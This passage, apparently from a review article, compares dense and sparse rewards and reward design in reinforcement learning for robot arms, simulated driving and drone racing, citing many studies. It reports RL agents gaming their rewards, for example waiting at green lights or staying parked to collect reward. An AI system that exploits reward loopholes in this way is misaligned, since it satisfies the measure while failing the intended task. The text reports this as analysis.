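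The time-penalty policies reached the target about three times faster than the others on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed in the target longer, which added over 500 points of reward. Vasan and colleagues then scored the policies on each other's training rewards. On the distance reward, the time-penalty policies matched the distance-trained policies on the easy task and beat them on the hard one. Policies trained with the distance or contact reward, however, did poorly on the time-penalty task because they had trouble slowing the fingertip almost to a stop.

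### Why the slowest reward may have worked best

The distance reward depends on how near the agent is to the target, not on how much nearer it has moved, so it is not potential-based and the shaping theorem does not guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged. But a changed best policy is probably not the main reason for the slow reaches. On each step outside the target, the agent receives at least 1 less than it would inside, so the distance reward also favours arriving early and staying. On the hard task, policies trained without the distance reward scored higher on it than policies trained to maximise it, so the distance-trained policies had not found the best behaviour under the reward they were trained on.

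One possible cause is that the policy gets stuck in a local optimum. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Vasan and colleagues for this risk with distance rewards. The Reacher results fit that explanation but do not establish it, because the set-ups differ in more than reward density.

The distance and contact rewards provide the cleanest test of reward density, since both used episodes of 1,000 steps. Policies trained faster with the distance reward, but those trained with the contact reward did as well or slightly better when both were scored on the contact reward. The large improvement appeared only with the time penalty, which also changed the rule for ending an episode.

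Ending the episode once the fingertip stops in the target, as the time penalty does, could matter in two ways. First, it changes the training data. Without this rule, an agent that reaches the target after 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode spends the other 950 there, so most of its later training data is about staying in the target. With the rule, nearly all the data is about getting there and braking. Second, the rule makes stopping part of the task, and a fingertip that has stopped is more likely to stay in the target. An agent trained with a distance reward and the same rule would help separate these effects from the effect of reward density, but the comparison did not include one.

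### How often the untrained policy has to succeed

With a time penalty, as with other sparse rewards, an agent first has to reach the target by chance. Vasan and colleagues therefore counted how often an untrained policy, with actions drawn at random from a normal distribution, reached the target in 20,000 steps. They varied this number by changing the time limit in Reacher and in a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup. Learning went better when the untrained policy reached the target more often. They judged from these results that an average of 10 arrivals in 20,000 steps was enough.

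The figure depends partly on how SAC stores and reuses experience. Ten arrivals in 20,000 steps is one in every 2,000, so the agent's memory of 100,000 steps would contain about 50. Each update used 256 stored steps, so about one update in eight would include an arrival (256 / 2,000 = 0.128). An algorithm that discards old experience, or has a smaller memory, might need a different number.

A longer time limit gives the agent more time to find the target, but it also lets a poor policy stay stuck longer in uninformative states, so it does not always produce more arrivals. On a real Franka arm, the untrained policy averaged 12.6 arrivals with a limit of 3 seconds, 13.0 with 6 seconds and 7.8 with 30 seconds. Vasan and colleagues recommend treating the limit as an adjustable setting of the learning method, because a timeout in their set-up moves the arm but does not end the task.

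Vasan and colleagues used this rule to set up four real robots, each of which learned from camera images with a reward of −1 per step. The Franka arm moved its wrist camera toward a bean bag, and a UR5 arm moved toward a red target on a screen. A Create mobile robot drove to a green sticky note, and a small wheeled robot called Vector found its charger. With the chosen time limits, the untrained policies reached their targets 11 to 18.8 times on average, and all four robots learned their tasks in five runs each. Vasan and colleagues give the training time as two to three hours, although the full runs on Vector contained about 4.4 hours of robot experience. All four robots were above the threshold, so the experiment supports the threshold as sufficient for learning but doesn't show what happens below it.

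Each policy learned from scratch on a real robot and then did the same task on the same robot, so this was not transfer. On the two arms, the researchers also compared the time penalty with a dense reward based on how much of the target the camera saw and how well centred it was. The time-penalty policies stayed on target longer but were only marginally faster, so the threefold gain in simulation did not carry over to the real arms.

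Vastola and Rajan arrive at a similar condition from theory. In their model, the sparse reward's pull toward the target is multiplied by a "hitting probability", which depends on how close the current policy's endpoint is to the target and how widely the agent explores. When this probability is small, the agent learns very little from each episode. Under their usual assumptions, training time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, so an agent takes much longer to learn to hit a target in open space than one on a flat surface. Training time grows polynomially if the situation varies greatly from one episode to the next, because learning then temporarily increases the policy's weights, which widens its exploration.

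A realistic problem can easily fall below the 10 arrivals in 20,000 steps that Vasan and colleagues wanted, as a larger reaching task shows. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, Weihing and Eivazi (2026) placed targets throughout the full workspace of a simulated UR5e arm. Random actions reached a 2 cm target in 0.1% of episodes, and the rate for a 1 cm target rounded to zero. With 125 steps per episode, 20,000 steps make 160 episodes, so random actions would reach even the 2 cm target only about 0.16 times on average. The dense reward was e^(−20d), where d is the distance to the target in metres, or about 0.14 at 10 cm and 0.82 at 1 cm. It trained significantly faster than a reward of 1 for reaching the target and produced more precise policies.

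The threshold helps explain why sparse rewards look good in some studies and poor in others. It may also explain why pretraining can help, since fine-tuned robot models may already succeed some of the time before reinforcement learning begins.

### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

The Reacher comparison used only SAC, and a different algorithm might have ranked the three rewards differently. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm performs well may end up with a reward that suits that algorithm better than others. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward overfit if it beats some alternative in the conditions used to choose it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. In the paper's survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial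 and error.

The test environment was Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and cannot eat while thirsty. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Performance is measured by the number of steps, out of 200 per episode, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

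Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. They ranked the rewards by the task measure, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. A smaller test compared the rankings of 107 rewards across four algorithms. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 and was highest between PPO and a related algorithm, A2C. One reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C.

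These scores add up the task measure over all of training, so they combine learning speed with the quality of the final policy. A reward could rank lower because an algorithm learned more slowly from it, even if the final policy was just as good. The result is strong evidence that a reward's usefulness for training depends on the algorithm, but weaker evidence about final policies. The experiment did not test zero-shot transfer.

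Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfit by the study's measure, meaning that they had already tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Because this test used standard algorithms and settings instead of the participants' own, it doesn't show whether their final choice was the best one for their own set-up.

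In the same study, 83% of the participants had written a reward whose best policy was correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% had when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. If the food is far away, the best policy under this reward is to stay hungry by the water, because the agent collects 0.5 on most steps there and avoids long thirsty walks back from the food. An engineer who checked the reward only in the easier layout would not notice the problem until retraining an agent in the harder one.

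Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, without working out how the rewards would add up over an episode. Any available algorithm could have learned from a sparse reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards anyway. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 people who tuned a reward for a simulated lunar lander also chose a dense one.

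Robot-arm experiments also show that the algorithm matters. Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl (2021), in *A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning*, trained four algorithms on four simulated tasks. The dense reward was minus the distance to the goal (or the tilt, for a pendulum), and the sparse reward was −1 whenever the agent was not at the goal and 0 when it was. Average success over 1,000 test episodes per policy was 77% with dense rewards and 63% with sparse ones, but the averages conceal large differences. These are the success rates for the two reaching tasks:

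| Algorithm | Reacher, dense | Reacher, sparse | Fetch arm, dense | Fetch arm, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 100% | 97% | 91% | 88% |
| TD3 | 98% | 8% | 94% | 82% |
| SAC | 98% | 97% | 81% | 82% |
| PPO | 6% | 8% | 90% | 4% |

With SAC, the choice of reward had almost no effect on success in either task, but with PPO on the Fetch arm, it determined whether the policy was good or useless. The results of Vasan and colleagues may therefore not apply to a team using PPO, even on a similar arm.

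The sparse reward also didn't produce faster reaches here. SAC's average test episode on Reacher lasted 53 steps with the dense reward and 56 with the sparse one. This was a different version of Reacher, so the result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it suggests that a penalty of −1 per step isn't enough by itself to make reaches three times as fast.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Support2Sim*, compared dense and sparse rewards on harder tasks. They trained a simulated Franka arm in four scenes that their system built from single photographs. The tasks were to put a banana on a box, stack one box on another, move a marker, and move a box from an upturned bowl to a marked area. Within each task, the PPO runs differed only in their reward. The sparse reward was 1 if the object was correctly placed and released at the last step, and 0 otherwise.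 The dense reward rose in stages as the arm approached, grasped, lifted, carried and released the object. Training lasted about 3 million steps with each reward, and 40% of training episodes began partway through the task, for example with the object already in the gripper.

Neither reward produced any successes in 128 test episodes on any of the four tasks. The dense-reward policies reached the object in all four tasks. They lifted the banana and held it up in 119 of 128 episodes (93%) but never finished placing it, and in the other three tasks they stopped before grasping. The sparse-reward policies did not reach the object from ordinary starting positions. Policies trained to imitate scripted demonstrations, some with added noise, succeeded 91% of the time on average, so the tasks were feasible.

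The policy trained with the dense reward clearly learned more of the task, but both policies had a success rate of zero, so the result gives no reason to prefer either final policy if only finished tasks count. The result also can't show how well either policy transfers, because the 128 test episodes drew new starting positions from the same random ranges as ordinary training episodes. Even in a changed environment, retention would be undefined because the source success rate was zero.

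In the crystal-alignment study described earlier, both rewards trained equally good policies, although the sparse one took longer. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* used a dense reward for each turn of the crystal equal to

100 × (previous angle from target − new angle from target) / (starting angle × √t)

where t is the number of the step. If the crystal starts 40 degrees from the target, a turn that brings it 10 degrees closer earns 25 on the first step and 12.5 on the fourth, so the reward favours early progress. The sparse version replaced only this term, with −1 per step, and kept the same bonus for reaching the target, which makes this a closer test of density than the Reacher comparison. Over five seeds on a cubic crystal, the slower reward did not produce a better policy, unlike on Reacher.

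The researchers compared the dense and sparse rewards only in simulation. They then trained agents with the dense reward on deliberately varied simulated patterns and used these agents to align real crystals with an x-ray instrument. The agents needed one to two more steps on average than in simulation. The researchers did not test a sparse-reward agent on the real crystals, so the results show that a policy trained with a dense reward can transfer well, but not whether the dense reward helped.

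In the same study, one dense-reward policy transferred badly. The researchers trained an agent to find one orientation in simulated cubic crystals of a single space group, a symmetry class that affects which spots appear in the x-ray pattern. On a second cubic space group, the agent went to a different orientation about 78% of the time, and on a third it went to the wrong one almost every time. An agent trained on a random mixture of all three space groups found the correct orientation in each. The reward was the same, so the improvement came from the more varied training, which also ran for twice as many steps.

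## Simulated driving: from training routes to unseen roads

Most of the robot-arm experiments tested a policy only in the environment where it had trained. Driving simulators are better suited to studying transfer because researchers can train a policy on some roads and run it, unchanged, on others. Khanzada and Kwon (2025) did this with dense and sparse rewards in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, using CARLA, an open-source simulator with a set of virtual towns, detailed vehicle physics and scripted traffic.

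### Two tasks, each with two rewards

In the lane-following task, the agent drives alone through a rural town with winding roads and has to reach the end of its route without colliding or leaving its lane. In the overtaking task, set in another town, the agent starts behind a slower car and has to pass it and return to its lane before a finish line. The slower car swerves slightly when the agent comes within 20 metres.

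In both tasks, the agent receives an overhead image of the road, with each kind of object in its own colour, plus signals for collisions and for crossing a lane marking. It picks one of ten combinations of throttle and steering ten times a second. An episode lasts at most 100 seconds.

The dense rewards add up these terms:

| Term | Lane following | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Reduction in distance to the goal | Progress along the waypoints |
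| Position | Penalties that grow with the square of the distance from the lane centre and of the heading error | Reward for staying in lane until close to the slower car, penalty for changing lanes early |
| Speed | Favours about 20 km/h along the lane | Favours 5 m/s (18 km/h) along the lane |
| Standing still | Small penalty below 1 km/h, large penalty after 10 seconds | The same |
| Errors | Penalty for each collision and each lane marking crossed | −500 for each collision |
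| Completion | +200 within 2 metres of the goal | +200 for first getting ahead, +200 for first passing and returning to the lane |

The sparse reward is 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 at every other step. The dense terms depend on exact positions taken from the simulator. No agent receives those positions as input, so policies trained with either reward observe the same kind of information about the road.

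### World models, hindsight and distillation

All the agents learned with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a world model alongside the policy. The world model is a network that compresses each image into a set of numbers called the latent state. From the current latent state and action, it predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. DreamerV3 trains the policy on sequences that the world model generates, each 15 steps long (1.5 seconds of driving), and uses a learned estimate of the return beyond that point.

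A sparse reward gives such an agent nothing to learn from until the car first completes a route. Hindsight experience replay lets the agent learn from failed attempts by changing their goals afterwards. Suppose the docking robot sets out for the dock in cell 4 but only gets to cell 2. The episode earns no reward, but the same moves would have succeeded if cell 2 had been the goal. The algorithm therefore trains on a copy of the episode in which cell 2 is the goal and reaching it earns the reward. The agent learns from many such copies how to reach places in general. Khanzada and Kwon made four copies of every stored sequence, each with a goal taken from up to five steps later in the same episode.

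Their own method uses the dense reward and the sparse reward one after the other. A teacher agent first trains on the dense reward. The researchers then freeze its world model and train a student from scratch on the sparse reward. Both world models process the images and actions from the student's driving, and training pulls the student's latent states toward the teacher's. It does so by adding these terms to the student's usual prediction error:

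‖h_S − h_T‖² + KL(q_T ‖ q_S)

S and T stand for student and teacher, h is the part of the latent state that the network computes without randomness, and q is a probability distribution over the rest. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. A similar pair of terms compares the two models' predictions of the next latent state. Training one network to reproduce another's internal states or outputs, as here, is called distillation.

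The student never copies the teacher's actions or its estimates of the return, so the dense reward can influence the student's policy only through the features in its world model. For example, the teacher's model has to represent the car's distance from the lane centre to predict the penalty for it. The student can then use that feature without receiving the penalty.

### Success on seen and unseen routes

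Khanzada and Kwon trained each kind of agent with three seeds and ran the finished policies on the training routes and on other routes in the same town. The table gives their average success rates, with retention calculated from them:

| Training | Lane following: seen | Unseen | Retention | Overtaking: seen | Unseen | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward (teacher) | 69.5% | 40.3% | 58% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
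| Sparse reward | 0% | 1.2% | – | 0% | 0% | – |
| Sparse, with hindsight | 66.3% | 45.5% | 69% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 32% |
| Sparse, with distillation (student) | 92.5% | 49.5% | 54% | 93.2% | 6.2% | 7% |
| Sparse, with both | 0% | 1.7% | – | 0% | 0% | – |

In lane following, the student had the highest success rate on unseen routes, 9 percentage points above the teacher. But it retained a slightly smaller share of its training-route performance than the teacher. It led on unseen routes because it had learned the training routes much better, and its policy was no more robust to a change of road. If it had retained the same share as the teacher, it would have succeeded on about 54% of unseen routes.

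The lane-keeping measurements fit this reading. On seen routes, the student averaged 7 cm from the lane centre and the teacher 8 cm, although only the teacher was penalised for being off-centre. On unseen routes, the averages rose to 74 cm and 82 cm. The penalty had produced accurate steering only on the seen routes.

The agent with hindsight replay had no teacher, so it allows a more direct comparison of the two rewards. It did slightly worse than the dense-reward agent on seen routes and 5 points better on unseen ones. This is modest evidence that the sparse reward transferred better in this task, though hindsight replay also changes the training data. However, the hindsight agent was less safe on unseen routes. It crossed lane markings 168 times per kilometre, against 69 for the dense-reward agent, and had 17 collisions per kilometre against 10, so the dense reward would still be the better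 choice where lane discipline matters.

In overtaking, the teacher and student succeeded about equally often on seen routes, so training performance does not explain the gap on unseen ones. Khanzada and Kwon correctly describe the student's result as a 27-fold improvement (6.17 / 0.23), but the student still failed on 94% of unseen routes. It also collided about as often as the teacher, roughly once every 37 metres. The hindsight agent's retention of 32% means little, because it almost never succeeded on either set of routes.

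On seen routes, the overtaking teacher reached the goal without a collision in 95.3% of episodes but completed an overtake in only 71.2%, so at least 24% of its episodes counted as successes without an overtake. The student completed an overtake in 93.3% of episodes. The teacher's dense reward also covered progress, speed and lane discipline, which may have let it earn a high reward without completing an overtake. Measured by completed overtakes, the teacher retained 1% of its performance on unseen routes and the student 12%.

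Hindsight replay may have helped only in the lane task because learning to reach a point halfway along a lane is useful for reaching the end. In the overtaking task, reaching a point beside the slower car does not complete the manoeuvre. The hindsight agent learned to get ahead of the other car on 45% of unseen overtaking routes, but it completed the manoeuvre on 0.2%.

These results support using a dense reward to train a world model, at least for performance on seen routes. They do not isolate the reward's effect on the student's policy, because none of the five agents combined distillation with the dense reward. The student's improvement over its teacher could come from the sparse reward, the distilled features or the second round of training. Distillation failed when combined with hindsight replay, which Khanzada and Kwon attribute to a harmful interaction between the two. This failure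 suggests that the method is sensitive to its details.

### A simple reward that is still dense

A reward can have fewer terms without becoming sparse. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) began with the reward of Roach, an earlier CARLA driving system. That reward adds up terms for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and orientation, which hand-written rules compute at every step. The rules are sometimes wrong, so a policy that maximises the reward can learn their mistakes.

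The sum also contains a loophole. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights often have long red phases and short green ones. Some agents learned to stay stopped when the light turned green, because it would soon turn red and they would earn the full speed reward again, and standing still carried no risk of a collision. In many training runs the agents eventually abandoned this behaviour, but their final policies still slowed down on the way to a green light, presumably to make it more likely that the light would turn red before they reached it.

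Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each p is a number between 0 and 1 that falls below 1 when the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit. A major infraction, such as a collision or running a red light, ends the episode. T is 1 for those two infractions and 0 otherwise.

For example, a car that covers 1 metre of a 1-kilometre route in one step earns a reward of 0.1. The speeding factor falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the car goes from 0 to 8 km/h over the limit, so at 4 km/h over, the same metre earns 0.05. If the car also breaks two of the six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning, a comfort factor of 1 − 0.5 × 2/6 reduces the reward to about 0.042. In CARLA, the comfort factor then applies for the next 500 steps. A collision 30% of the way along the route carries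 a direct penalty of only 1, but the car also loses up to 70 in reward from the rest of the route.

The total reward for an episode cannot exceed 100, so a car cannot accumulate extra reward by waiting at lights or by driving in circles, as the bicycle did in the early shaping experiment. The best behaviour under this reward is also the best under CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. The reward is dense, since the car receives some at almost every step on which it moves forward legally, so its success is not evidence that a reward given only at the end of an episode would work.

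The researchers trained both rewards with PPO and two mini-batch sizes. A mini-batch is the set of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over for each update of the network. These are the driving scores, averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum of many terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (route completion with penalties) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

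The older reward did better at the usual mini-batch size of 256, which agrees with earlier reports that simple rewards give too little guidance in traffic. It did worse at 1,024, where many of the agents trained with it stayed parked because this earned them good position and orientation rewards. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches make updates less random, which makes it harder to escape a local optimum. Another possibility is that training was too short, because the same amount of experience allows only a quarter as many updates when each uses four times as much data. By the end of training, the agents had begun to learn to accelerate but not to steer.

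Testing only one of these mini-batch sizes would have led to the wrong general conclusion about the rewards, a risk Booth and colleagues warned about in their study of reward overfitting. At their better settings, the two rewards score 38 and 34, a small difference compared with the variation between seeds. The practical advantage of the simple reward is that it allows large mini-batches, and with them more parallel simulators and more data. With 300 million training steps instead of 10 million, and a mini-batch of 16,384, the driving score rose to 64. The same paper reports 22 for Roach with its original settings. That 42-point gap also reflects 30 times as much data, different training settings and a wider view of the road, so it does not measure the effect of the reward alone. A rule-based planner that knew which hazards were coming scored 73.

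None of these scores measures transfer to new towns, which Jaeger and colleagues state they did not investigate. They trained in eight CARLA towns and tested on 36 routes in six of them. The training routes came from a random generator, so the test routes may have been new as complete routes, but they used streets from the training towns.

### Moving the reward to another simulator

Jaeger and colleagues also applied their method to nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. They trained a new policy on 500 million steps of nuPlan experience instead of reusing the CARLA policy, so the experiment tests whether the reward and training recipe work in a second environment. Even the reward needed changes for nuPlan.

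A nuPlan episode lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. Once the car finishes, a reward for route completion gives it no reason to avoid a crash, and the researchers found that agents drove aggressively to make quick progress. They therefore added a survival bonus of 0.4 points per step for 150 steps, which made up 60 of the 100 points available in an episode. The original reward made up the other 40. They also dropped the penalties for running red lights and stop signs, since these violations are not part of nuPlan's score.

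The new policy scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the agent. The best purely imitation-based planner in the comparison fell from 89.6 to 82.7 between the same two conditions. A simple explanation for this difference, unrelated to the reward, is that the researchers had trained their agent on an equal mix of replayed and reactive traffic.

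They then reached 93.9 and 93.1 by training for twice as long and returning to an additive reward. The new version added terms for time to collision, speed and comfort to the one for route completion, in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. In preliminary tests this reward made driving worse in CARLA, where agents could collect the added terms by never setting off. The same incentive exists in nuPlan, but each car there starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so the agent cannot avoid driving. A reward that works well in one environment can therefore fail when engineers retrain with it in another, even if the task is still to drive safely along a route.

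### Learning to drive among copies of oneself

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single driving policy in their own simulator, Gigaflow, and tested it without further training in three outside simulators. They used self-play, in which copies of the learning agent also control the other participants. Self-play is best known from competitive games such as Go, where the goal is to beat the opponent, but here each driver had its own destination, and up to 150 drivers shared a map. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in Gigaflow in under ten days on eight graphics processors.

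The reward has nine parts. A driver receives 1 for each waypoint or destination it reaches. A collision at v metres per second subtracts α + 0.1v, where α is a random number between 0 and 3. Leaving the road subtracts up to 3, and crossing the line at a red light subtracts up to 1. Smaller terms discourage harsh acceleration, reversing and wasted time, and encourage forward movement and driving along the centre of the lane.

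Some of these terms apply at every step but add little to the return of a car that drives normally. The reward for forward movement is 0.0025 per second, or at most 0.9 over the longest episode of six minutes, which is less than the reward for one waypoint. The reward function is therefore dense by the usual definition, but most of the reward depends on events. The researchers still found the forward-movement term useful because it sped up early training and helped the cars avoid gridlock.

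Each driver draws its own reward weights at random at the start of an episode, and the network receives those weights as inputs. For example, the total penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is 4 for a cautious driver with α = 3, but only 1 for a reckless one with α = 0. One network therefore learns many styles of driving, and each driver has to cope with neighbours whose weights it does not know. This is a partial exception to the rule that a reward has no effect once training ends, because an engineer can still change the weights in the input. Lowering the weight on red lights, for instance, makes the car more likely to run them.

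The policy beat the specialised systems in every comparison:

| Benchmark | Self-play policy | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The comparison scores for CARLA come from the researchers' own runs. Their Longest6 result cannot be compared with CaRL's 64, because Jaeger and colleagues used a harder version with much faster traffic.

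Of the five results, the one on nuPlan is the most convincing evidence of transfer to new roads. The eight training maps were CARLA maps, which the researchers had stretched, skewed and mirrored into 128 versions, so the CARLA benchmarks differed from training mainly in traffic, physics and scoring. The nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks use maps of real cities, which the policy had never encountered. But on Waymax, the researchers used the endpoint of the recorded human drive as one of the policy's goals, and Jaeger and colleagues object that this can reveal which lane the human chose. On nuPlan, the self-play policy scored slightly higher in reactive traffic than the CaRL policy that had trained in nuPlan with a reward matched to the benchmark's score (93.8 against 93.1). The self-play policy used about a thousand times as many training steps, but its simulator was so fast that training needed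 a similar amount of computing overall.

All of these tests took place in simulation, and the policy received positions and speeds directly instead of extracting them from camera images. The study's most striking figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from tests in Gigaflow, the simulator used for training. Those tests had less random disturbance than training did, and every driver was set to be cautious, so the figure measures reliability in an easier version of the training environment.

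### How traffic lights changed the best policy

The self-play study also shows how the reward and the training environment work together. Gigaflow discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of everything after it by about 3%, and a two-minute wait by about 33%. For a driver with four waypoints left, worth 1 each, the short wait reduces the discounted return by at most 0.13, far less than a red-light penalty of 1. The long wait could lower it by up to 1.3, which would make running the light the better choice.

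A long red light could make the reward favour running it, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at 10 seconds in training. Drivers with a substantial red-light penalty then had no incentive to run one. The trained policy does not track how long it has waited, and the researchers found that it also stopped for much longer red lights in the benchmarks. Using the frozen policy in a new environment with long red lights may work better than retraining it there with the same reward, since retraining could teach it to run them.

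### What varied training contributes

The self-play policy trained with random reward weights, changing maps and many kinds of drivers at once, so its scores alone cannot show which of these mattered most. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes variation in almost every part of the simulator. Drivers ranged in size from a pedestrian to a large vehicle, and differed in acceleration and steering. Traffic lights had random timings, and in a fifth of episodes none of them worked. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally could not detect other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. *TerraZero* (2026), a later driving simulation study, credits the policy's robustness to the combination of self-play and domain randomisation, which means deliberately varying the training environment.

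Self-play may be the less important of the two. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained as the only learning car with one that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. Both trained in traffic that included recorded and rule-based cars. Self-play had no consistent advantage across six evaluations, even though its policies received twice as many updates. This result does not rule out a benefit at larger scale, since ten copies in mixed traffic are far fewer than Gigaflow's 150.

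The evidence that training on varied roads helps is much clearer. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports results for pure self-play on different numbers of training maps. In tests among cars that followed a standard rule-based driving model, the score rose from 0.30 with 10 maps to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.89 with 50,000. The share of tests in which the policy caused a collision fell from 42.8% to 3.8%. This suggests one reason for the collapse in overtaking. The agents there practised on a fixed set of starting positions in a single town, so they may have learned when to turn on those particular stretches of road.

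Varied experience does not correct a mismatch between the training reward and how the target environment scores driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained self-play policies with a reward much like Gigaflow's, but on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. They ran the policies in CARLA without further training. Driving scores on the three CARLA benchmarks were between 17 and 30, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and trained on far less experience, which probably accounts for part of the gap. But one of their two policies completed 67% to 84% of the average route and lost most of its points to infractions, many of which its training reward had never penalised.

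Stop signs are the simplest case. They looked the same as yield signs on the Tartu map, so the researchers did not penalize driving past either sign. In CARLA, the policies usually stopped only if another car was coming. Of the 117 violations the researchers watched, 62% happened when no other car was present or the policy's car did not need to give way.

The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found two causes. About 84% came from a difference in definitions. The training reward penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red, but CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line and not fully entered the intersection when the light changes. In the other 16%, the car swerved into the oncoming lane to go around the stop line, which covered only its own side of the road. The training reward did not penalise this manoeuvre, so the policy also used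 it in CARLA, where it counted as an offence.

Sisask and colleagues also found that their policies could drive in CARLA only if the simulated physics varied slightly during training. They multiplied each car's steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which they hid from the policy. The policy therefore had to correct its course as it drove, because it could not rely on a command having exactly the expected effect. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

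## Drone racing: from simulation to real flight

Domain randomisation, which helped driving policies transfer between simulators, also helps policies transfer from simulators to real aircraft. Drone racing is a common test of this. A quadcopter has to fly through a series of gates in order as fast as it can, and most teams train it with a dense reward for progress toward the next gate. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, instead rewarded drones for getting ahead of an opponent and found that the resulting policies transferred better to real flight.

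### The reality gap and domain randomisation

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between a simulator and the real world, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a policy performs in the two. Batteries contribute to the reality gap because their voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of power, which reduces the available thrust. Simulators rarely model this, so a policy that relies on full thrust in a tight turn may fly wide in reality. Policies can also exploit a simulator's errors and score well with manoeuvres that would fail on a real drone. The performance gap can still be small if the policy tolerates these differences.

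Domain randomisation trains a policy to have that tolerance. The simulator draws new values for properties such as thrust and drag, usually at the start of each episode, and the policy has to fly well across the whole range. The method also works for images. In *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), a policy trained on varied simulated images coped better with changes in lighting than one trained only on real ones.

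Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, kept a progress reward fixed and changed only the amount of randomisation. At the 10% setting, for example, they multiplied each property of the simulated drone by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. They flew each policy three times for 12 seconds on a real drone, then repeated the flights in simulation from the same starting conditions. These are the averages for the smaller of their two drones:

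| Randomisation | Simulated speed (m/s) | Real speed (m/s) | Speed gap (m/s) | Gates passed, simulated | Gates passed, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.78 | 6.53 | 2.25 | 46 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 8.46 | 7.10 | 1.35 | 46 | 38.7 |
| 20% | 7.56 | 6.55 | 1.01 | 43 | 35.3 |
| 30% | 6.86 | 6.36 | 0.50 | 41 | 37 |
| Wide enough for both drones | 8.59 | 6.36 | 2.24 | 42 | 31 |

The policy trained without randomisation soon stopped passing gates. Among the others, the policy that lost the least speed between simulation and reality was not the best. The 10% policy lost nearly three times as much speed as the 30% policy, but it still flew faster in reality and passed more gates. The policy with the widest randomisation also lost a lot of speed, but it could fly both drones. In simulation, policies specialised for one drone crashed almost every time on the other.

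### A reward for progress and a reward for being first

The usual progress reward is

r = d(previous step) − d(current step)

where d is the distance from the drone to the centre of the next gate. A drone that gets 10 cm closer in one step earns 0.1, and one that moves 10 cm further away loses 0.1. Pasumarti and colleagues replaced it with these rewards and penalties:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
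| Passing a gate while leading | 10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap while leading | 50 |
| Crash that ends the flight | −2 |
| Each step in contact with something | −0.1 |
| Each step | Small penalty that grows with the square of the commanded rotation rates |

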